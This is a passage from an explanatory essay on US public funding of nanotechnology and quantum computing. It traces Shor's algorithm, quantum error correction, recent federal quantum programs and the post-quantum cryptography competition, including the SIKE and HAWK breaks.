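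Clinton's promises of 2000 are a harder test. By a common estimate, the text of the books in the Library of Congress would take up about 10 terabytes. Six of today's 2-terabyte memory cards hold 12 terabytes and fit into a cubic centimeter, so memory chips have more or less met the goal of fitting the library into a sugar cube. The program's early targets included a laboratory demonstration of a terabit memory chip by 2006, according to the National Research Council, but manufacturers did not announce chips of that capacity until about 2017. Single carbon nanotubes are more than ten times as strong as steel, but materials made from large numbers of them are much weaker. Doctors still have no routine test that can detect a tumor of a few cells.

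In 2023 PCAST recommended that Congress end or substantially revise the 2003 nanotechnology act because the field had matured. Agencies were now more likely to ask for solutions to specific problems, which might involve nanotechnology, than for nanotechnology itself. Roco would count this change as success, but one would also expect it if much of the program had been ordinary chemistry and materials science under a temporary name. The National Academies opposed ending the act and proposed renaming the program the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, with a focus on shared laboratories. In April 2026 the National Science and Technology Council said it was still considering this advice.

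Drexler and his allies say that the government never pursued nanotechnology's founding goal. The strongest argument for this view is that advocates of molecular manufacturing had created much of the public excitement about nanotechnology, and the program used that excitement to fund other work. Critics then treated the absence of molecular machines as a sign that the idea had failed, although almost nobody had received money to test it. Even the National Research Council's skeptical 2006 committee called for experiments.

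Calling molecular manufacturing the founding goal goes too far, because the government's plans never included a general-purpose molecular factory. The National Research Council listed nanorobotics among the areas where agencies planned to work together, but it was a small item. Drexler is right, though, that the program did not test his proposal. Roughly $40 billion of other research provides very little evidence about whether a molecular factory is feasible. Dozens of other countries also started nanotechnology programs, and none made molecular manufacturing its main aim. Scientists elsewhere may have shared the American doubts, or their governments may just have copied the American program.

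### How far atomic precision has come

In 1981 Drexler proposed designing proteins, using them to build molecular machines, and then using those machines to build stiffer ones. Researchers have largely achieved the first step. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and its structure matched the design almost atom for atom. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that his colleagues had designed by computer.

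DNA turned out to be an easier material for some purposes, because its strands pair according to simple rules. In 2006 Paul Rothemund, at Caltech, folded a long strand of viral DNA into chosen shapes about 100 nanometers across. He mixed it with more than 200 short strands, each of which bound to particular places on the long strand and pulled them together. National Science Foundation grants helped pay for this work, so the initiative's largest funder did support a method that advocates of molecular machines welcomed.

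There has been less progress on the second step. In 2010 Ned Seeman's group at New York University built a small assembly line from DNA. A DNA walker moved past three stations, and the researchers could set each station to transfer a gold particle to the walker or keep it. This allowed eight possible products, and the group made all eight. In 2022 Baker's group reported designed proteins that fitted together as an axle and a ring, but random heat motion turned them and nothing drove them in one direction. All these devices are soft and work in water, and none can build a stiff machine.

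Other researchers have tried to skip the first two steps by using a microscope tip to handle atoms directly. In 2003 a team in Osaka used mechanical force alone to pull a single atom out of a silicon surface and put another in its place. This was a small version of what Drexler had proposed, done on a strongly bonded material.

A few public programs then funded such work openly. In 2008 a British research council gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, £1.67 million to test proposals for building diamond with a tip. His group flipped pairs of silicon atoms between two positions but did not build a diamond structure. In the same year DARPA and a Texas state fund backed a project of about $10 million led by Zyvex Labs, a company founded to pursue molecular manufacturing. The Department of Energy held a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing in 2015 and later paid for several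 small projects. The British and Texan awards together came to about $13 million, or 0.06 percent of the nanotechnology spending US agencies reported for 2001 to 2015.

Zyvex improved a 1990s method that starts with silicon covered by a single layer of hydrogen, which makes the surface fairly unreactive. Electrons from a microscope tip knock off chosen hydrogen atoms, and molecules of a gas then bond only to the bare spots. In 2022 the company began selling a machine that draws patterns with 0.77-nanometer pixels. The tip has to work in a vacuum and is very slow, and the method mostly produces flat patterns in a few materials, so it is still far from being able to manufacture complex objects.

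Michelle Simmons and her colleagues in Sydney found a use for the method that does not require large quantities. In 2012 they reported a working transistor based on a single phosphorus atom, which they had placed to within one atomic position in a silicon crystal. They wanted to use such atoms in a quantum computer, and the Australian government later invested in the company Simmons founded to build one.

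## Why did governments keep paying for quantum computers before one worked?

When Simmons and her colleagues reported their single-atom transistor in 2012, US agencies had been funding research on quantum computers for more than 15 years. Nobody had built one that could beat an ordinary computer at anything useful. The funding continued mainly because a 1994 mathematical result gave an intelligence agency a reason to find out whether the machine was possible, even if the answer turned out to be no.

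### Feynman's and Deutsch's arguments

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of both, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability of measuring the corresponding value. Two qubits need four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits need 2ⁿ.

In May 1981, at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference, Feynman explained why this makes nature hard to simulate. Describing 50 particles with two states each takes about 10¹⁵ amplitudes. Describing 300 takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no ordinary computer could store them. Feynman suggested building a computer out of parts that themselves obey quantum mechanics. Three hundred such parts could imitate 300 particles without storing the amplitudes.

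This was a strong argument that such a computer was possible, because real matter already behaves as the computer would have to. Paul Benioff, an American physicist, had also shown in 1980 that a quantum system could carry out the steps of an ordinary computation. But Feynman did not explain how to control 300 quantum parts, and the main use he proposed was simulating physics.

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, made the argument more general in 1985. He described a single programmable machine that could imitate any finite physical system, and he showed that it could do some tasks in fewer steps than an ordinary computer. In his example, a function f takes one bit and returns one bit, and the task is to find out whether f(0) equals f(1). An ordinary computer has to calculate both values. In the version that textbooks now give, a quantum computer uses f only once:

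1. It starts with equal amplitudes for the inputs 0 and 1.
2. It applies f in such a way that an input's amplitude changes sign if f returns 1 for that input.
3. It recombines the amplitudes, so that their sum goes to one output and their difference to another.

If f(0) and f(1) are equal, the difference is zero and a measurement always gives the first output. If they are unequal, the sum is zero and a measurement always gives the second.

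Measuring a quantum computer returns only one result and destroys the rest of the superposition, so the machine can't simply try every answer at once and pick the right one, although people often describe it that way. The programmer has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and people know how to do this for only some kinds of problem.

Deutsch's problem was a toy example, and *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (Scholten, Williams et al., 2024) describes the quantum algorithms of this period as interesting in theory but largely impractical. A funding agency could have accepted all of Feynman's and Deutsch's arguments and still seen no reason to pay for a quantum computer.

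### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Such a computer could therefore break RSA, a widely used method of encryption. An RSA user publishes a number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can read the user's messages, and no one had published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

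Shor used much older number theory. If a number a shares no factor with N, the remainders from dividing a, a², a³ and so on by N repeat after some number of steps, r. If r is even, a^(r/2) − 1 and a^(r/2) + 1 often each share a factor with N.

For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so r = 4. Then 7² − 1 is 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 7² + 1 is 50, which shares the factor 5.

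An ordinary computer can easily do every step except finding r, which may have hundreds of digits when the number being factored is as large as those used in RSA. Shor's algorithm puts a huge range of exponents into superposition, calculates all their remainders together, and applies an operation that makes the amplitudes cancel except near values that reveal r.

When Shor's quantum factoring algorithm uses simple arithmetic, the steps it needs grow roughly with the cube of the number's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times as many steps. With the best ordinary method of the time, going from a 1,024-bit number to a 2,048-bit number makes factoring about a billion times harder.

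The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had two reasons to care about quantum computers. It could use one to read other countries' secrets, and another country could use one to read American secrets, including messages it had recorded years earlier. Gil Herrera, the agency's director of research, said at an event covered by MeriTalk that "if we don't understand what the state of the technology is", the agency cannot tell policymakers when they need to change.

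That reason holds even if the machine is unlikely to work. An official who gave it a 5 percent chance would still have wanted early warning, because replacing the encryption on government systems takes many years. Good evidence that the machine could not work would also have been useful, because the government could have gone on using RSA. Fusion had no such funder, since evidence that a fusion plant was impossible would mainly have given Congress a reason to stop paying for one.

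### The noise objection

Many physicists doubted that anyone could run Shor's algorithm on a number large enough to matter. Rolf Landauer of IBM, who had spent decades studying the physical limits of computing, proposed that papers on quantum computing carry a warning that the scheme "probably will not work". An ordinary computer keeps pushing each bit back to 0 or 1, so small errors disappear. The amplitudes in a quantum computer can take a continuous range of values, so a slightly wrong one looks just like a right one, and small errors can build up from step to step.

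Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who studied single atoms and photons in Paris, made the experimental case against large quantum computers in *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?* (1996). A stray photon or a fluctuating field can carry away information about a qubit, which destroys its superposition just as a measurement would. This process is called decoherence, and the more qubits a machine has, the sooner it happens to one of them. Haroche and Raimond knew that theorists had begun to design error-correcting codes, but they expected the codes to become extremely difficult to use beyond a few qubits. They thought experiments with a few qubits would teach physicists more about decoherence than about computing.

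Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes several billion operations, and even rare errors, if uncorrected, would ruin a computation that long. If each operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, a computation of 1,000 operations finishes without error about 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 operations does so about once in 22,000 attempts.

The objection also came from people who understood the experiments. Haroche later shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physics for measuring and manipulating single quantum systems.

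### Codes and a threshold

An ordinary computer can protect a bit from errors by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and reading the qubits to take a vote would destroy the superposition. In 1995 Shor found a way to correct errors without copying the state or destroying the superposition, and Andrew Steane at Oxford independently found another soon afterwards.

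A three-qubit code stores a qubit with amplitude α for 0 and β for 1 as a state with amplitude α for 000 and β for 111. Measurements can then check whether neighboring qubits agree without revealing their values.

| Error | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree |
| Qubit 1 flipped | Disagree | Agree |
| Qubit 2 flipped | Disagree | Disagree |
| Qubit 3 flipped | Agree | Disagree |

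The two checks show which qubit to flip back. They give the same results for 000 as for 111, so they reveal nothing about α or β and leave the superposition intact. They also make Landauer's small errors correctable. If a qubit has drifted slightly, the check usually returns it to its original state and occasionally turns the drift into a complete flip, which the next step can correct. Errors can also occur in the sign of an amplitude, and Shor's full code used nine qubits to correct both kinds.

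The checks also rely on faulty qubits and operations, so correcting errors could introduce more errors than it removes. In the late 1990s, several groups of theorists worked out how low the error rate must be for correction to help. Suppose a code can correct any single error in a block of qubits. The block then fails only if two errors happen together, which has a probability of about cp², where p is the chance that one part fails and c is the number of pairs of errors that do damage. Encoding helps if cp² is less than p, which means p must be below the threshold, p_th = 1/c.

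Engineers can then encode the encoded qubits again. After k rounds,

logical error = p_th (p/p_th)^(2^k).

A logical qubit is made of physical qubits and protected by the code. If p = 0.001, p_th = 0.01 and k = 3, the logical error rate is 0.01 × (0.1)⁸, or 10⁻¹⁰. The table compares this with a machine whose parts have error rates above the threshold. The last column assumes seven qubits per block and leaves out the extra qubits for the checks.

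| Rounds (k) | Error if p = 0.001 | Error if p = 0.02 | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.04 | 7 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 49 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Almost certain failure | 343 |

When the error rate is below the threshold, using 343 times as many qubits can reduce it by a factor of ten million. A computation of three billion operations would then finish without error about 74 percent of the time. Above the threshold, each round of error correction increases the error rate.

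This result, the threshold theorem, shows that fault tolerance is possible: a long quantum computation can run reliably on unreliable parts. But the usual proofs rely on several assumptions:

- Errors on different qubits are independent, or nearly so.
- The error rate of each part does not rise as the machine grows.
- The machine can work on many qubits at the same time and has a steady supply of fresh ones.
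- An ordinary computer can interpret the checks quickly and reliably.

Engineers still had to build parts that met the theorem's conditions, and in the 1990s they were far from doing so. Early estimates of the threshold ranged from about one error in a million operations to one in ten thousand, much lower than any laboratory could achieve with two qubits. In the following decade, theorists designed codes that could tolerate almost one error in a hundred, which closed part of the gap without any improvement in the hardware.

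Like Lawson's criterion in fusion, the threshold theorem gave funders a number to measure progress against. It also went further than Lawson's criterion, because engineers who met its conditions could control the errors caused by noise in a quantum computer of any size.

### The first patrons

Charles Clark, a physicist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began organizing a workshop in late spring 1994, as news of Shor's result spread by e-mail. It was held in Gaithersburg, Maryland, that August. According to NIST, it was the first major workshop on quantum computing, and people from the intelligence agencies attended alongside physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists.

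NIST already had much of the equipment for an early quantum computing experiment because David Wineland's group in Boulder, Colorado, was using lasers to control single ions (charged atoms) to make better atomic clocks. In July 1994 Artur Ekert, a physicist at Oxford, spoke about quantum computing at a conference in Boulder. Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller, who were in the audience, then designed a computer made of a row of ions. Lasers would set each ion's state, and the ions would exchange information by rocking back and forth. Wineland and Christopher Monroe realized they could test part of this design with their clock equipment, and in December 1995 they announced the first logic gate that worked on individual qubits.

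This made the early research cheap and gave NIST a reason to fund it even if nobody ever built a quantum computer, because better control of ions would still have improved NIST's clocks.

The US government issued its first public call for research proposals in the field in 1996, according to *Quantum Computing @ MIT* (Vasconcelos 2020). Much of the money came from the NSA and from the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for the intelligence agencies, but professors usually applied to the Army. Henry Everitt of the Army Research Office handled most of the calls and most of the NSA and ARDA funding for universities, according to *Quantum Information at NIST and the Federal Research Agenda* (Williams 2004). He also chaired an informal group of agency officials that met twice a year. Channeling the money through the Army probably helped the NSA reach university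 scientists, who already knew how to apply for Army grants.

DARPA spent about $100 million on a program that ran from 2001 to 2005. At about $20 million a year, it cost less than a tenth of what Congress appropriated for magnetic fusion in fiscal 2000. The program also supported work that could be put to use sooner than a quantum computer. NIST's share, for example, went mainly to quantum communication, which doesn't require a quantum computer. It lets two parties use single photons to agree on a secret key and detect anyone who intercepts the photons.

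Other governments were paying too. Williams listed programs in Europe, Japan, South Korea, China and Australia, most of them costing a few million dollars a year. The Australian center, which was trying to place phosphorus atoms in silicon, spent more on that approach than any American program spent on a single one.

Herrera says most major advances in quantum computing trace back to NSA funding. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the first quantum gate came out of NIST's work on clocks. But the NSA did support the Australian work on silicon and a type of superconducting qubit from Yale that IBM and Google now use.

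### What applicants had to promise

The Army Research Office's *Experimental and Theoretical Development of Quantum Computers* (2004) shows how closely the patrons directed this research ten years after Shor's discovery. ARDA had commissioned a roadmap for quantum computing from scientists in the field. Applicants had to explain how their work would follow the roadmap or go beyond it, and to link their milestones to it. They could apply for four kinds of support:

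| Type of proposal | Purpose | Expected request |
|---|---|---|
| Concept maturation | A large team develops one kind of qubit | $500,000 to $1 million a year for four years |
| Short-term innovative concept | One or two investigators explore a new kind | Under $300,000 a year for one to three years |
| Quantum algorithm | Theorists look for new uses | Under $200,000 a year for up to three years |
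| Graduate fellowship | A US citizen joins a funded group | Under $50,000 a year for three years |

The Army gave each large team four years to design a logical qubit and show by theory that it was feasible and could be scaled up. In that time the team also had to demonstrate physical qubits, operations linking them, and enough error correction to remove the main obstacles to building a logical qubit, but it did not have to build one. Reviewers would visit in the second year, and if the team had missed its milestones, the Army would cover only student-related costs in the third year and nothing after that. The 1980 fusion act had set a deadline for the whole national program, but the Army set one for each team, so it could drop one approach without giving up on the others.

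Theorists instead had to assume that a fully functional quantum computer existed, find a problem it could solve, and compare their algorithm with the best one for an ordinary computer. They had to count every qubit, operation and repetition. The Army would also consider proposals on what quantum computers could not do, which makes sense because it wanted to know which codes were safe.

The Army no longer accepted separate proposals to answer a single question, develop a technique or make a measurement for what it called "traditional" kinds of quantum computer, though scientists could still do such work within a larger team. None of these machines existed yet, but the word "traditional" suggests how settled the main approaches had become.

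By 2010 funders' interests had narrowed further. The Army Research Office's *Development of Quantum Computing Technology* (2010), a joint call with the NSA, asked mainly for solid-state qubits, ways to move quantum information between them, and ways to check that components worked. It discouraged proposals on quantum algorithms, the foundations of quantum mechanics, and new kinds of qubit that were not clearly competitive with existing ones, because they had little chance of funding.

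The NSA may have lost interest in other algorithms because it already had the one it cared about most, or it may have left theory to other agencies. Either way, a theorist with an idea for a useful application would have found less support from this program in 2010 than in 2004.

It was still hard to tell which kind of qubit would succeed, and, as with fusion in the 1960s, choosing one early would have been a mistake. In 2001 researchers used seven nuclear spins in a molecule to factor 15, but that method loses its signal as the number of qubits grows. Superconducting qubits, which are tiny electrical circuits cooled almost to absolute zero, looked much worse at the time. William Oliver of MIT told Vasconcelos that when he joined the field in 2003, these qubits kept their quantum state for only about 20 nanoseconds, and most researchers considered them a laboratory curiosity. Of a batch of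 ten, two might work very well, four tolerably and four not at all. By 2019 improvements in design, materials and manufacturing had made them one of the leading approaches.

### From the 2008 plan to the 2018 act

In December 2008 the White House set out the official case for this research in the National Science and Technology Council's *A Federal Vision for Quantum Information Science*. Nine agencies and military laboratories were already doing this research. The council wanted to find out how powerful a quantum computer would be, whether there were limits to controlling quantum systems, and what new states of matter such systems might produce. It did not promise a quantum computer or give a date for one.

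The council also acknowledged that nobody had proved that quantum computers could efficiently solve problems that ordinary computers cannot, though there were good reasons to think so. For example, someone could still have found a fast way to factor numbers on an ordinary computer.

Ten years later, Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, which authorized about $1.2 billion over five years for research, new centers and training. President Trump signed it that December. Unlike the 1980 fusion act, it did not commit the government to building a particular machine by a particular year.

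Agencies reported roughly $450 million of quantum research in fiscal 2019 and about $1 billion a year by fiscal 2022. Some of this increase may be relabeling, as in nanotechnology. The act also led to five Department of Energy research centers, which received $625 million in 2020 and were promised another $625 million in November 2025, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces $625 Million to Advance the Next Phase* (2025).

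Some of the act's main provisions lapsed in 2023, and Congress was still considering in June 2026 whether to renew them, according to The Quantum Insider's *Trump Administration Executive Order Places Quantum at Center of Federal Technology Strategy* (2026). Congress kept appropriating money for the research despite the lapse.

### Error correction begins to work

In 2024 Google showed that adding qubits to a code could reduce errors, as the threshold theorem predicted. It stored a logical qubit in three sizes of the same code on a superconducting chip called Willow. Each increase in size cut the error rate roughly in half. The largest version used 101 physical qubits, failed about once in 700 rounds of checking, and kept its state more than twice as long as the best single qubit on the chip.

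This demonstrated that the step Haroche and Raimond had doubted most was feasible. But Google only stored a qubit and did not compute with it, and one error in 700 rounds is far from 10⁻¹⁰. If each increase in size kept halving the error, reaching 10⁻¹⁰ would take more than 20 further increases and about 5,000 physical qubits for each logical one. Better physical qubits would reduce this number. The record failure rate of 0.0005 percent, on Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine in 2026, is roughly 50,000 times higher than 10⁻¹⁰, though the two figures may count different operations.

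Meanwhile, theorists had been reducing the size of the machine needed to break RSA-2048, the version of RSA with 2,048-bit numbers. In 2012 the estimate was around a billion physical qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million could do it in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the number to less than a million, although the computation would take up to a week. In February 2026 the Australian company Iceberg Quantum proposed a design that needs fewer than 100,000 and depends on error-correcting codes that link distant qubits.

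The estimate therefore fell by a factor of about 10,000 in 14 years through better algorithms and codes alone. The last three estimates all assume physical qubits that fail about once in 1,000 operations, and no one has run such a machine at close to these sizes. Still, the trend was the opposite of fusion's, where further study mostly showed that a larger machine was needed.

Scholten and colleagues expected in 2024 that quantum computers would become economically useful before they could break codes. They reasoned that some useful problems might need only short computations, which a machine can finish before noise ruins them, while code-breaking needs long ones. They acknowledged that many known useful applications need about as large a machine as code-breaking does, which makes their conclusion less certain. Several of them worked for companies that build or invest in quantum computers.

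### What remains of the sceptics' case

Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, argued in *The Case Against Quantum Computing* (2018) that useful quantum computers would not be built in the foreseeable future. The state of a 1,000-qubit machine has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁰, continuous amplitudes, and he thought nobody could ever control that many.

This argument is weak, because engineers do not set the amplitudes one by one. They control operations on one or two qubits at a time, and the amplitudes follow from those. Describing 1,000 coin tosses also takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ probabilities, but tossing 1,000 coins is easy.

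His point about the threshold theorem is better. No real machine meets the theorem's assumptions exactly, and he complained that theorists had not said how closely a machine must meet each one. Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued that noise in a quantum computer would be correlated in ways that stop error correction from working. Google's results count against the strong form of this view, because errors fell as the code grew. But in a simpler test on the same hardware, Google also found the kind of problem the sceptics had warned about: bursts of errors that hit many qubits at once, about once an hour. The bursts kept the error rate from falling below about 10⁻¹⁰. That may be low enough for some computations, and engineers may be able to remove the cause.

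Dyakonov was right about the schedule. ARDA's roadmap had set a goal for 2012 of using about 50 physical qubits to run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits with full fault tolerance, and he pointed out that nobody had done this by the end of 2018. A Harvard-led team came closer in December 2023, when it ran algorithms on up to 48 logical qubits made from 280 atoms. In the largest runs, though, it threw out results with detected errors instead of correcting them.

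By late 2026 the view that noise must ruin every long quantum computation was hard to defend. People could still reasonably doubt that a large machine would be affordable, or that it would have enough uses besides breaking codes.

### Federal orders and federal shares

The US government now wants a working quantum computer by 2028. On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed two executive orders. One sets deadlines for agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, and the other commits the government to delivering at least one quantum computer for scientific research to a Department of Energy facility. The next day, the department announced Quantum Genesis, a program to meet that commitment. Zhang (2026) pointed out in *DOE Launches 'Quantum Genesis' Initiative* that neither the orders nor the announcement specified where the money would come from. Quantum companies told Semafor that the order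 had not materially changed how they operated, since they were already competing to build such a machine.

Some money followed in September through a $215 million competition that pays American companies as they reach set milestones (Bracken, 2026, *Energy competition aims to 'maximize' US chances in quantum race*). The winners are to have at least 100 logical qubits by 2028, according to Ivezic (2026) in *DOE $215M Q Competition*. In June the Quantum Computing Report gave the target as 150 to 250, so the Department of Energy may have lowered its minimum. Both targets are well below the roughly 1,400 logical qubits in Gidney's 2025 design for breaking RSA-2048. The competition is for a scientific instrument, closer to what Feynman proposed than to what the NSA first paid for.

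The Department of Commerce is spending more. In May it signed letters of intent with nine companies for $2.013 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, and it would take a minority stake in each (Department of Commerce, 2026). The total includes $1 billion for IBM to set up a factory for superconducting chips. By September 8 the department had signed final awards with five of the companies, worth up to $775 million, according to *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026). GlobalFoundries can receive up to $375 million, and Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum up to $100 million each.

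When they signed, D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum gave the government shares worth their full awards, but about half of the cash depends on meeting milestones (Ivezic, 2026, *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*). If the share prices hold, taxpayers could get their money back even if the machines are of little use. The arrangement could also create a conflict of interest, because DARPA is testing whether IBM's design can be worth more than it costs while another part of the government plans to own a stake in IBM's chip business.

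The Department of Energy has not yet made clear how it will judge whether a quantum computer is useful. *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that by October the department had named eight scientific problems on which to test the first machines but had published no benchmarks for them. A company could therefore deliver 100 logical qubits on time before anyone had agreed what the machine should be able to do.

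## Has research on a technology's dangers paid off before the technology existed?

Cryptographers began replacing the codes that a quantum computer could break long before anyone could build one. Many people now use the replacements without knowing it, and the work may also have helped protect against a danger that nobody had planned for. Research on the hazards of nanotechnology has a weaker record. Regulators learned useful things about a few materials, but most of these were already on the market, and almost none of the money went to studying the self-copying machines that had first alarmed people.

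### Recording now, decrypting later

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, and the bank proves its identity with a digital signature. They then encrypt the traffic with a symmetric cipher, in which both sides use the same key. Shor's algorithm would break the public-key methods that most of the internet has relied on, including RSA. Symmetric ciphers are much safer. The best general quantum attack on a cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, and doubling the length of the key raises that to about 2¹²⁸.

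A spy agency can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later, once it has a quantum computer that can break the encryption. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June, gives this risk as a reason to act now. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026), the NSA says adversaries are already collecting such traffic.

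Scholten and colleagues describe the risk as a race between the growth of quantum computers and the replacement of old encryption. Recording makes the race harder to win, because the defender has to finish years before the machine arrives. Michele Mosca, one of Scholten's co-authors, had earlier proposed a simple test. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. Some data will be exposed if

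x + y > z.

If an agency needs 5 years to change its encryption and its records must stay secret for 25 years, a quantum computer built within the next 30 years would expose some of those records.

### The NSA's notice and NIST's competition

Some of the replacements for RSA were proposed before anyone knew that a quantum computer could break it. In 1978 the American mathematician Robert McEliece proposed a public-key system based on error-correcting codes, and no one has found a fast quantum attack on it. For years few people used such systems, because their keys were inconveniently large and RSA seemed safe.

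In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to quantum-resistant methods "in the not too distant future". Shor's algorithm would also break the elliptic-curve methods the agency recommended, and it advised organizations that had not yet adopted them not to spend much on doing so. Some cryptographers wondered whether the agency knew of a secret breakthrough, but it may simply have acted early because the change would take years.

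NIST opened a public competition in December 2016. It accepted 69 complete submissions from around the world, and over the next five years anyone could try to break them. NIST cut the field to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020, chose four winners in July 2022, and published three standards in August 2024. One of the standards, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key, and the other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for digital signatures.

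### How to test a defense against a machine nobody has

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A toy version shows how such a system can hide a message. Its arithmetic wraps around at 101, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The receiver picks a secret number, here 17, multiplies it by some random numbers and adds a small error to each result. The receiver then publishes each random number with its altered result.

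| Random number | Times 17, wrapped | Error | Published pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | +1 | (5, 86) |
| 23 | 88 | −1 | (23, 87) |
| 40 | 74 | +2 | (40, 76) |

The sender adds up some of the pairs, say the first and third, and gets (45, 61). To send a 1, he adds 50, about half of 101, to the second number, which wraps around to 10. To send a 0, he leaves the second number unchanged. The receiver gets (45, 10) and subtracts 45 × 17 from 10, which wraps around to 53. That is close to 50, so the message is 1. A result close to 0 would have meant 0.

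Anyone could work out the secret from a single pair if there were no errors, but the errors force an attacker to find a secret that almost fits every pair. That is easy here because there are only 101 secrets to try, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 secret numbers and wraps around at 3,329.

Researchers could look for weaknesses in this scheme without a quantum computer. Theorists had already defined which operations such a computer can perform, so a cryptographer could write out a quantum attack and count its steps on paper. NIST likewise set its security targets by how much computing an attack would take. At the lowest level, breaking a candidate had to take at least as much computing as finding the key of a standard 128-bit cipher by trial and error. Candidates also had to resist attacks from ordinary computers, and researchers could try those immediately on small versions.

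This definition covered what the attacker's computer could do but not what attacks the attacker might devise. No one has proved that the lattice problems are hard. People believe they are hard because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them, so confidence in their hardness depends on how many people tried and for how long.

### SIKE and HAWK

By 2023 attacks had broken about half of the 69 original candidates, at least in their smallest proposed sizes, according to a count by Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered the competition. Most of these failures came early, but SIKE lasted until 2022. It was based on an idea from 2011, and its security depended on the difficulty of retracing a secret path between elliptic curves. NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study on July 5, 2022. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, in Leuven, Belgium, published an attack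 that recovered a key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Each SIKE user had to publish a few extra points along with the curve at the end of the path, and the attack used those points and a theorem from 1997 to recover the path.

Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019. They combined it with an elliptic-curve method, and an attacker would have had to break both, so the later attack on SIKE exposed nobody in that trial.

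NIST held a second competition to find more varied signature schemes, and HAWK was one of the entries. In May, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) listed it among the nine remaining candidates. According to an accompanying report, a main challenge for HAWK would be to better understand its "relatively novel security assumptions". Two months later the AI company Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and one researcher, who was not an expert on lattices, gave occasional guidance.

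HAWK hides a highly regular lattice by transforming it. The model found a symmetry that the transformation preserves. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that an attacker can use this symmetry to recover the key by finding the shortest vectors in a lattice of about half the expected dimension. The number of steps in that search grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the exponent. For HAWK-256, a small version meant for practice attacks, the number of steps fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

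The full-sized versions were still impractical to break. HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but small size was HAWK's main attraction. They confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on July 29, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The two failures are mostly good evidence for open competition, because the attacks came before either scheme became a standard. They also show that a scheme can survive long scrutiny and still fail. SIKE's central idea had lasted 11 years, and HAWK had passed two rounds of review. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. His colleague Daan van Gent thought that only one modest step had been missing, and a person reached similar results later the same week.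 The attack on HAWK may have depended less on a rare insight than on hours of work, which AI makes much easier to supply.

It also helped that anyone could check an attack on HAWK-256 by seeing whether it produced the key. The same model took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. That attack would take far too long to run, so two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

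### Doubts about the winners

In November 2026 Anthropic gave cryptographers a result that bears on the standards themselves. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, describes a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. As the blocks that make up the lattice get larger, the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected.

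The attack is infeasible at the sizes in use, since even the smallest versions would require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The standards also keep every block at size 256 and gain security by adding blocks, so the slow growth does not directly apply to them. But the group expects others to improve the attack soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will matter in practice. It recommended continuing to adopt the standards, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and standardizing more alternatives even if they are less efficient. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

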